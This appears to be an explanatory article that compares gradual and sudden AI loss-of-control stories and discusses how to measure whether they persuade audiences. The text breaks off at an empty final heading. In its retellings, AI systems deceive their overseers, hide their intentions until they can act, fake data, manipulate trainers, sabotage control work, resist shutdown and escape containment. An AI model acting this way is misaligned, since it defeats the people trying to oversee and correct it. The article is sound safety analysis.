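# Gradual loss-of-control stories in communicating AI risk, and the evidence on whether they persuade

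## What is a gradual loss-of-control story?

A gradual loss-of-control story is a narrative in which humans lose the ability to steer society through many small steps rather than a single seizure of power. People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) tell such stories to the public and to policymakers, often in place of the better-known sudden-takeover story, in which one AI system or a coordinated group quickly gains decisive power over humanity. Some of them expect the gradual version to be easier to believe, but there is little evidence on whether it is. The only direct experiment so far is a small pilot, and the rest of the evidence comes from studies of related messages.

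In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom told the sudden story in a form that many later writers borrowed. Katja Grace summarised it in four phases in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for an online reading group on the book. First, researchers build an AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. Fourth, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans first so that nobody can oppose it.

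In a gradual story, a supermarket chain might instead let an AI system choose its suppliers because the system gets better prices than the human buyers did. Competitors do the same because those that keep human buyers lose money. Banks hand over lending, hospitals hand over staff rotas and later triage, and a finance ministry starts drafting its budget with a system whose work no civil servant has time to check. Nearly every step saves money, and most please people. Twenty years later, a new government tries to change course, but the staff who knew how to run things have left, the advice on how to do so comes from the same systems, and the government's orders no longer have much effect.

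The characters in the supermarket story pass a point of no return, after which people can no longer recover control, but they don't notice it and couldn't name the day it happened. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote an early and much-cited story of this kind, *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought there might be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

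In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely define control, and propose that it is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humans can lose control without any machine gaining it. In the supermarket story, for example, no AI replaces the government, but the government can't achieve its goals. Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree and of level, so a town might lose its say over the food supply and still run its own schools. They conclude that AI far short of superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans) is enough to cause such losses.

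### Three meanings of "gradual"

"Gradual" can refer to how fast AI abilities grow, how fast humans lose control, or the absence of any AI system plotting to take control. Arguments about gradual stories easily go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

*AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, defines takeoff as the growth in AI ability from roughly human level to superintelligence, and a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety, had in mind a "hard" takeoff, which would last weeks or even hours.

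The transfer of control happens within institutions, and it can run at a quite different speed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this "passive" loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or to have much reason to try. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems among the causes.

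Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could displace humans from the economy, culture and the state until humans have irreversibly lost their influence. This could happen without a coordinated grab for power or a sudden jump in AI ability. The opposite category is "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves work to undermine human oversight. Active scenarios usually involve a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, but the gradual scenario does not require one.

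Specialists tend to mean the active kind when they say "loss of control". According to the 2025 report, researchers had focused mostly on unintended active scenarios. The loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers active scenarios and leaves the passive kind to a footnote and a separate discussion of human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* narrows the focus further to AI that seeks power, on the ground that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. That is a sensible choice for a technical assessment, but it means that a listener who looks up the phrase after hearing a gradual story will mostly find material about active scenarios.

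A story can be gradual in one of these three senses and not in another. AI abilities could rise sharply within a year while courts, ministries and armies take twenty years to hand over their work, because laws and habits change slowly. Abilities could also grow slowly and people still lose control suddenly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a path on which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Although the collapse is sudden, this still counts as a gradual loss-of-control story here because society breaks down without an AI seizing power.

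A gradual story can also include deception. Half of Christiano's is about AI systems that seek influence and therefore appear as harmless as possible for as long as that helps them. Bostrom's sudden story also has a long quiet period, in which the AI hides its intentions until nobody can resist, a moment he calls the "treacherous turn". The early stages of the two stories could look much alike to an outside observer.

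| Scenario | Growth in AI ability | Loss of human control | Does an AI plot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, takeover | Explosive | Sudden, after hidden preparation | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, first part | Slow enough for wide use | Slow, with no clear moment | No |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Slow enough for wide use | Slow build-up, then probably a rapid collapse | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental | Slow, across economy, culture and state | Not necessary |
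| Kasirzadeh, accumulative path | No superintelligence necessary | Slow weakening, then a triggering event | Not necessary |

The meanings are separate but related. A slow handover requires time for people to put AI to work across society, and a fast enough takeoff doesn't leave that time. Christiano concedes that the faster he imagines the takeoff, the more his expectations resemble a sudden loss of control, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory. So anyone confident that takeoff will last only weeks has good reason to reject gradual stories as descriptions of the future, however well they work in outreach.

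### Where the sudden picture came from

The sudden story grew out of a theory that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design, that the improved version would improve it further, and that before long no human mind could keep up. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from this "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's contribution was to stress that an AI could rewrite the procedures it thinks with, which humans have never been able to do to their brains, so that each gain would speed up the next. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* documents his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about this in late 2008 ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff).

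Bostrom explained how rapid AI improvement could lead to power through a "decisive strategic advantage", which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. If one project's AI improves explosively, it may reach that position before rivals can catch up. An AI with goals its makers don't share has every reason to behave well until then and none afterwards. A surprise attack follows almost deductively from these two steps.

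Each step is open to dispute. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in Grace's notes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. In a comment under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget. He pointed out that the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose 1,000-fold, and would command only a modest fraction of world output even after a 10,000-fold rise. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in ability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

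Five years later, Christiano opened *What failure looks like* by describing the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He said failure would probably not look like that. He did not rule it out, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

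The stereotype persisted after Christiano described it in 2019. Kasirzadeh calls the "decisive" view of AI catastrophe the conventional one, and Kulveit and colleagues, writing a year after her, begin by remarking that risk scenarios usually portray a relatively sudden loss of control. Both are presenting alternatives and benefit from a sharp contrast, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of scholars do not hold the decisive view. Still, Christiano's description of the standard image at the time seems fair.

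### Stories, arguments and forecasts

A story describes particular events in order. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, and critics can challenge each premise separately. A forecast gives a probability or date for an event and can later be checked against what happened. The literature on gradual loss of control contains all three, sometimes within a few pages of each other. Kulveit and colleagues present an argument in six numbered claims. Christiano says he is telling a story, but he also forecasts a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

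The difference matters because each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before. The whole sequence then has a chance of about 35 percent. Christiano concedes of his own work that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely, even if the general worry behind it is sound. Kasirzadeh sets her thought experiment in 2040 and has automation eliminate nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The number makes the scene concrete and should not be read as a prediction. This is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scenario planning, which develops plausible futures to see how risks might materialise, whereas forecasting predicts events from past and present data.

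Audiences may mistake a story for a forecast. They may then reject the whole danger because one episode looks silly, or accept it because the episodes are vivid. These reactions, and experiments on how persuasive a story is, provide little evidence about whether the underlying argument is right.

### What a message can change, and how to measure it

A communicator who tells a gradual story may be after any of four outcomes:

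- belief, such as thinking it likely that humans will lose control to AI
- concern, which covers how much a person worries and how high AI ranks among their worries
- policy support, for instance backing for compulsory safety tests or a pause in development
- action, such as writing to a legislator, giving money or changing a vote

A message can change one of these outcomes without changing another. The supermarket story may convince someone that people are gradually losing control but also that nobody can stop it, so their belief rises while their support for any given law does not. Another reader may already favour strict regulation because of concerns about jobs or privacy, which leaves little support for the story to add. Acting also takes more time or money than ticking a box on a survey, so stated support may not lead to action. A claim that a story "works" is therefore incomplete unless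 it specifies the outcome.

The persuasive effect of a message is the change it causes compared with not receiving it. Comparing people who chose to read a gradual story with people who didn't won't reveal that effect, because people who seek out such stories were probably more worried to begin with. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read the story or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so a clear difference afterwards can be attributed to the story.

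Some studies have no control group and question the same readers before and after reading. This costs less but gives weaker evidence, because people may change their answers after guessing what the researcher hopes to see, or because the first round of questions made them think.

Researchers can use a control group to test whether a gradual story persuades people at all. To test whether it persuades them more than a sudden-takeover story does, they also need some participants to read a sudden-takeover story under the same conditions. When each participant sees only one of the messages, the design is called a between-subjects experiment.

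Effect size is a measure of how large a difference is. A common version divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with story} - \text{average in control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If concern on a seven-point scale averages 4.3 among readers of the story and 4.0 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size d is 0.2, which is small by convention. A randomly chosen reader of the story would then be more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

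The size of an effect is separate from how certain researchers can be about it. With 50 people in each group, an observed d of 0.2 has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 0.4, so the true effect might be fairly large, nil, or slightly negative. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, researchers need about 390 people per group. Comparing two stories takes even more people, because both may change readers' views, and the difference between their effects may then be smaller than either effect. If one story has an effect of 0.3 and the other 0.2, a study needs nearly 1,600 readers per story to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

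## What happens, step by step, in the best-known stories?

Researchers testing whether a gradual story persuades people have to choose one, and the best-known stories differ in what goes wrong. In Paul Christiano's story, institutions use AI to chase goals they can measure and neglect what people want. In Holden Karnofsky's, companies try to train their AIs to behave well but may only teach them not to get caught. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy, a culture and a state that stop serving people once they can run without them. Karnofsky's AIs deceive people on purpose, which the account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require, so a reader could find one story convincing and the other absurd.

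### Christiano: goals that are easy to measure

Christiano begins *What failure looks like* by comparing two goals. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and use whichever work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't proceed by trial and error. They have to understand the question, because no quick result will show whether their help was any good. Christiano gives several similar comparisons. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and a person's wealth on paper is easier to measure than their actual control over resources.

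People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, widens this gap because it lets people search through far more strategies. Suppose a police force wants fewer reported crimes, and one strategy in a thousand works by discouraging victims from coming forward, which lowers the count more than any real prevention would. A force that tries 20 strategies has about a 2 percent chance of finding one like this. If an AI system tries 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent, and the system will choose that strategy because it scores best.

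In the story, institutions hand more and more of their work to systems that pursue proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Companies use profit as a proxy for value to their customers. Profit and value rise together at first, but eventually the most profitable strategies are to manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Investors in these companies try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces make people feel safer by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation also stops serving its purpose, because a law can win approval either by solving a problem or by making it harder for voters to see.

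For a while, people notice these failures and fix them by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, nobody can work out the fixes unaided, so people turn to AI for those too, and it again pursues something measurable. Eventually, large reforms conflict with the simple goals of millions of automated systems.

In Christiano's story, many people sense that something has gone wrong and some campaign for reform, but most of their demands miss the cause. A few countries slow down and then fall behind the others economically and militarily. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are going badly, because people do get richer for a while and the new abuses look much like old ones, such as corporate lobbying. The systems also pursue the appearance of prosperity as one of their measurable goals, so it is no longer good evidence of how things are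 going.

By the end of this first part, humans have lost any real ability to influence where their society is heading. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and it can happen without anyone dying. Today's human values survive as one fairly weak force among many while civilisation spreads to other stars.

### How the slow story can end suddenly

The second part of *What failure looks like* adds AI systems that seek influence. Developers build an AI by searching through enormous numbers of possible programs and keeping those that do well in training. A program that sought influence would try to do well, because developers deploy programs that perform well. Its scores would therefore look like those of a program that aimed only to do the task.

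Christiano says he doesn't know how often such programs would appear. One worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few match what its developers intended. But developers change their systems a little at a time, so they may arrive at one that does roughly the right thing while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear unless people worked to prevent it.

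Once influence-seeking AI had appeared, people would struggle to get rid of it. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, the best way for an AI to gain responsibility is to seem nice. Catching a deceiver requires understanding more than the deceiver does, so when AI outthinks humans, only another AI can do it, and that AI may be seeking influence too.

These systems start by making themselves useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes its money and disappears, or a police system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that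 would alarm them enough to act.

Influence-seeking systems gain most by cooperating with existing institutions until society relies so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. They then gain more by securing a strong position in whatever follows the collapse. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response, their failures make the shock worse, and more systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. The survivors can't rebuild as they would after an ordinary disaster, because the influence-seeking systems are still there and too sophisticated to remove.

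In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions. Humans pass the point of no return some time before they discover it. A communicator who wants to avoid the sudden-takeover story therefore has to decide how much of the story to tell, because a listener who remembers only the collapse will be left with something close to the "stereotyped image" that Christiano was trying to replace.

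### Karnofsky: training that makes incidents rarer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on his blog Cold Takes in January 2023. Participants in the pilot experiment read a shortened version. Karnofsky assumes that AI capable of automating most scientific research arrives fairly soon, in a world much like today's that has done little to prepare. He made the events concrete so readers could picture them, but he considers the details very unlikely to come true.

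The story opens with AI systems that answer customers' questions. Some of them give false information about products, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. The companies set up situations in which a system might misbehave, then penalise bad answers and reward good ones. The faults become much rarer. Some observers celebrate because the market seems to take care of safety, since nobody can make much money from a chatbot that insults customers.

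Over time, AI systems become about as helpful to a research team as a top human scientist. They make AI software more efficient and design better chips to run it on, so progress speeds up. Companies begin giving them open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones, and reward whatever looks like success to human judges. An AI can earn that reward by succeeding or by misleading the judges. Soon, some AIs fake data to make a new algorithm appear to work. Others, told to make money, break into bank accounts. Some form relationships with the people who train them and manipulate their emotions to get better ratings.

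The companies respond as they did with the chatbots, and the incidents again become rarer. Most of the argument depends on this step. Trainers can only penalise misconduct that they discover, so an AI that never steals gets the same score as one that steals only when nobody will find out, and training could produce either. Trainers may also penalise a theft they discover long afterwards, so the AI that steals does better the further ahead it plans. Karnofsky suggests that such an AI could eventually have a reason to defeat humanity, because it could then give itself whatever feedback it liked.

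He sets out the disagreement as a conversation between two people, A and B, at a leading AI company. A is pleased because the company can soon build a model ten times as big as any other. B worries that AI could defeat humanity. A points to a chart on which concerning incidents fall steeply as the AIs become more powerful, and expects the incidents to disappear in a big enough model. B replies that the chart would look the same if the AIs had become more patient and better at avoiding detection. When A asks for evidence, B says that a company imposing a risk on the whole world should have to show that the risk is low.

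B is right that the chart can't distinguish honest AIs from ones that are careful not to get caught. Karnofsky compares the situation to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while officials caught many of his rivals using drugs. Investigators later concluded that he had led an unusually sophisticated doping programme. Better detection could solve the problem in principle. Karnofsky thinks one way to achieve it might be "digital neuroscience", his term for working out an AI's aims from its inner workings, but in the story this research is slow and poorly funded.

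A wins the practical argument anyway. B proposes lobbying for regulation, tighter security and a larger budget for safety research. A objects to each proposal that a less cautious company or another country would take the lead. Similar conversations take place in many companies, mostly with the same result. Soon AIs manage the finances of large firms, help politicians draft laws and develop military strategy, and much of the work of building these AIs is done by other AIs.

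The warnings then become hard to miss. Digital neuroscience improves, and its readings often suggest that an AI is seeking as much power as it can get undetected, although experts dispute what the readings mean. A bank loses a huge sum because its own AIs switched off the security system for an outside AI. A new AI-rights party takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs manipulated or bribed its members. People around the world call for a halt, but others blame the incidents on a few faulty systems. By the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, developers have already replaced the AI responsible with a better one.

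At the end, AIs openly run companies and even countries, some through humans they have bribed or threatened and some by force. They may kill the remaining humans as a nuisance or leave them alive with no say in anything. Karnofsky points out that this could happen faster and with fewer warnings. He also says that his argument for worrying about misaligned AI is far from conclusive, and that training by reward and penalty might work. Even then, he thinks things could go badly wrong, for example if an authoritarian government used obedient AI to make its rule permanent.

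This counts as a gradual loss-of-control story because humans give up control through many separate decisions to deploy AI, and they could stop at most of them. It's also "active" in the specialist sense, since the AIs work against human control for much of the story.

### Kulveit and colleagues: a society that doesn't need people

Kulveit and colleagues wrote an argument with no characters or dates, but its steps can still be put in order. They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people can make them do so directly, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes and obey rules. It is easy to overlook how much this need protects people, because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could manage without them.

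In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output has gone to labour for over a century. An office worker can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money by being useful to someone else. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do that too, and nearly everything else that requires thought, most people will no longer be able to earn money by working.

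Competition drives the change, as it did in the supermarket story, and expectations speed it up. When firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in learning it. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Workers may get no early warning from their pay. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of the transition and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so for years workers could reasonably conclude that the pessimists were wrong.

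The result could be mild or severe. In the milder case, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, economic growth is strong and people stay well off, perhaps on a state income or returns from shares, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the severe case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies may also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

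Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs spread through people, so a belief that badly harmed its followers tended to die out as their communities failed. When AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting any human. People begin this process willingly because AI companions are patient and AI entertainment is cheap. As a small early example, the paper describes "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, and the example shows only that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce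 it easily.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls, but automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they start. Elections might continue as usual. Politicians would still vote on laws, but they would rely on AI systems for guidance on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

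These losses speed each other up. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings them looser rules and more profit. Even sensible remedies can cause trouble elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it prevents poverty but makes citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them for money. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they know. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and it is their best answer to the objection that governments would step in.

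The account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't prove that stepping in would fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the account makes matters worse and that it leaves out public resistance, which might slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue. They expect these mostly to delay the process, because any country that adopts them gives up money and power that its rivals can take. The process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they think could plausibly lead to human extinction.

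### Critch: competition with interchangeable players

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is an earlier story about an automated economy. "Multipolar" means that many actors hold power and none dominates. In the story, software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with each other, because they can close deals faster that way, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

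Regulators can't follow what these firms are doing, partly because the firms have switched to digital currencies that leave no ordinary paper trail. The courts do little to help because American competition law judges firms mainly by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers have plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms' facilities for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. Production then uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

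Critch tells the story three times and changes who does what. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure will push someone or other to take each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

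Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same pressure, but Critch shows more clearly what it implies for prevention. In Karnofsky's story, a reliable way to make AI honest would remove most of the danger. But if one company in Critch's story made its AI perfectly safe, a competitor would take that company's place in the production web. Critch therefore wants measures that reduce competition, alongside work on making individual AI systems safe.

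### Two faster stories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027, some 300,000 copies of its system Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. A leaked memo causes a public outcry, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and come to depend on it, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. An economic boom follows. American and Chinese AIs then make a secret bargain under cover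 of a peace agreement, and in mid-2030 the system they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *AI 2027* also has a more hopeful ending. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another fast story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, using a vast number of chips. During this run, Sable plans to escape the company's control and hides this from its makers. Copies of it later get out, acquire money and find human helpers. Sable then causes a pandemic with an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to replace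 lost workers, which gives Sable still more computing power and machinery. Eventually it no longer needs humans, and they die out.

In both fast stories, people willingly rely on AI for a time, much as they do in the gradual ones. In *AI 2027*, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe for government takes a few months, and a single line of AI systems plans it from within. The table compares *AI 2027* with the gradual stories.

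| Story | Time span | Do the AIs deceive? | What the public sees | Point of no return | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first part | Slow, no dates | They manipulate people in pursuit of measurable goals, without a hidden plan | Rising wealth and a vague sense that something is wrong | Perhaps none that people could agree on | Humans can't steer society |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Slow build-up, then probably a rapid collapse | Yes, by appearing harmless | Useful services, occasional failures, then breakdown | When society couldn't recover from many systems failing together | Humans lose all control |
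| Cold Takes | Begins a few years before AI transforms science, then speeds up | Yes, and training may make them better at it | Fewer incidents, later some very alarming ones | No exact moment, but too late once many people demand a halt | AIs run everything, and humans are dead or powerless |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental, no dates | Not necessary | Growth, convenience and efficient public services, at least at first | No exact moment | Permanent disempowerment, plausibly extinction |
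| Critch | A few years to replace most staff, then no dates | Not necessary | Plentiful cheap goods | When people depend on the firms and can't shut them down | Extinction as vital resources run out |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Mid-2025 to mid-2030 | Yes | A scandal, then an economic boom | Around the end of 2027 | AI kills almost everyone |

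## How have gradual stories been used in public outreach, and how were they received?

Christiano and Critch wrote for forum readers who already knew the debate about AI risk. Later writers retold the gradual story for blog readers, newspaper readers and policy officials, and by October 2026 CBS News was telling it to a national audience. The retellings became more concrete and came closer to describing the reader's own job. Specialists responded to them, and pollsters asked the public about similar futures, but nobody has measured how many people the retellings persuaded.

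### Retelling the story for lay readers

Karnofsky's 2023 posts on Cold Takes were an early attempt to reach people outside the field. He used a cycling scandal, rude chatbots, and two colleagues arguing over a chart to illustrate pressures that Christiano had described abstractly, so readers needed no background in machine learning.

Kulveit and colleagues began with a long academic paper in January 2025. They gave the argument its own website and took a version to a large machine learning conference under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

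David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, then wrote an op-ed for the Guardian. The paper is about economies and states, but in the op-ed he addressed the reader directly. A passage quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes friends losing their jobs and struggling to find new ones, companies freezing hiring because next year's AI will be better, and more and more of "your own job" becoming accepting an assistant's suggestions. He ended by proposing to track AI's influence, regulate it, help people organise, and learn how to steer civilisation. A government could start on the first two fairly soon, but the last is closer to a research programme.

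Duvenaud took a different approach on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, arguing that people's control over their governments is already weak. His most obvious example was North Korea, where citizens would have changed the system long ago if they had any real say. This makes the story less strange, because AI only has to weaken control that was never strong, but a listener could also conclude that people don't have much control to lose.

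For policy readers, Benjamin Boudreaux of the think tank RAND worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model how AI could erode human agency. In an interview reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire as *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he described three mechanisms. AI can take a decision away from people altogether, join the group that decides, or choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last, "agenda control", the most subtle. For example, a city's planning system might consider forty bus routes and show the council only three, so that the councillors vote freely but never hear about the other thirty-seven.

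Boudreaux says gradual loss of control "might not even feel like a loss", which makes it hard to dramatise. He instead suggests things officials could measure, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These measures would be useful to officials even if people never lost control.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* simplified the argument the most. In its story, the reader runs Hammer Co., which employs people to shape steel heads, fit handles and keep the accounts. A technology company releases Hammer Bots, which work all night and cost far less. The reader has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. But a competitor buys the bots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and Hammer Co. has to do the same or go out of business. CBS then asks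 the reader to imagine this happening at every company.

The example explains very well why decent people would go along with the process, but not how they would lose control, since voters could still tax a factory that runs without workers. To fill that gap, CBS describes armies that automate because their enemies have, and Kulveit repeats the paper's comparison with oil states.

CBS also gives a lot of space to lost skills. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that once people stop practising a skill, nobody will be able to step in when the system fails. The central argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on lost skills, because people could keep every skill they have and still lose influence if nobody needed to pay for those skills. Mitchell's remedy is "strategic friction", which means requiring human involvement at set points in the work. A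 company that did this alone would be slower than its rivals, and Hammer Co. shows what happens to slower companies. The remedy would therefore probably need a law that applied to every company.

### How specialists reacted

Kulveit (2025) reports in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that many specialists avoided the argument. He had discussed it for about a year and a half with people who could engage with other arguments about extinction from AI, and he kept noticing the same reactions.

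In the "shell game", listeners answer a worry about one institution by pointing to another. When Kulveit says that automation will cost people their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that a state may care less about citizens it doesn't need, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will protect people. When he says that culture may drift too, they look for an economic or political fix. Each reply is reasonable, but the same cause is weakening all three institutions at once. Kulveit met this pattern most often among people who specialise in one of the three.

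He uses "flinch" to mean that a listener's attention shifts to something more comfortable. A researcher might follow the economic argument but then want to discuss whether machines will ever be better than people at giving massages, rather than what the argument implies for governments. Others decide they are hearing Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI again.

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the aims people intend, preferred to leave gradual loss of control for future AI to solve. They argued that an AI on our side would solve it, and that we are doomed anyway if the AI isn't on our side. Kulveit replied that a powerful company or government would probably build such an AI, after weaker systems had reduced people's influence over those institutions. He also suspected that researchers find it easier to build careers and get funding by working on more familiar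 risks.

One technical researcher's response fits this account. The researcher couldn't refute the argument but had far more ideas about technical alignment than about the new worry, and admitted that this created "an impulse to dismiss" it.

Other readers offered simpler explanations in the LessWrong comments on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. One thought most people hear a short summary, find it wrong and see no reason to read further. This commenter had done so too, partly because they expected a faster takeoff and more concentrated power. Another blamed the effort involved, since they knew the authors and had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper but still didn't find it easy. A third wanted a detailed picture of how the state might look in five years, which the paper's small examples didn't provide. Someone else disliked the name, because "gradual" suggests many decades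 and the process might take only a few years.

Kulveit's observations can't settle which explanation is right, because a person who is avoiding an argument and a person who has judged it unlikely may both change the subject. He calls his account subjective and ends by saying he doesn't know what is really going on. One reply in the thread pointed out that these reactions seemed specific to this community and that people elsewhere engaged with the argument differently. For example, a senior employee at a very large technology company had sent a commenter in the thread the paper's website, in a tone the commenter summed up as "holy smokes, we are totally screwed".

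### How people received the faster stories

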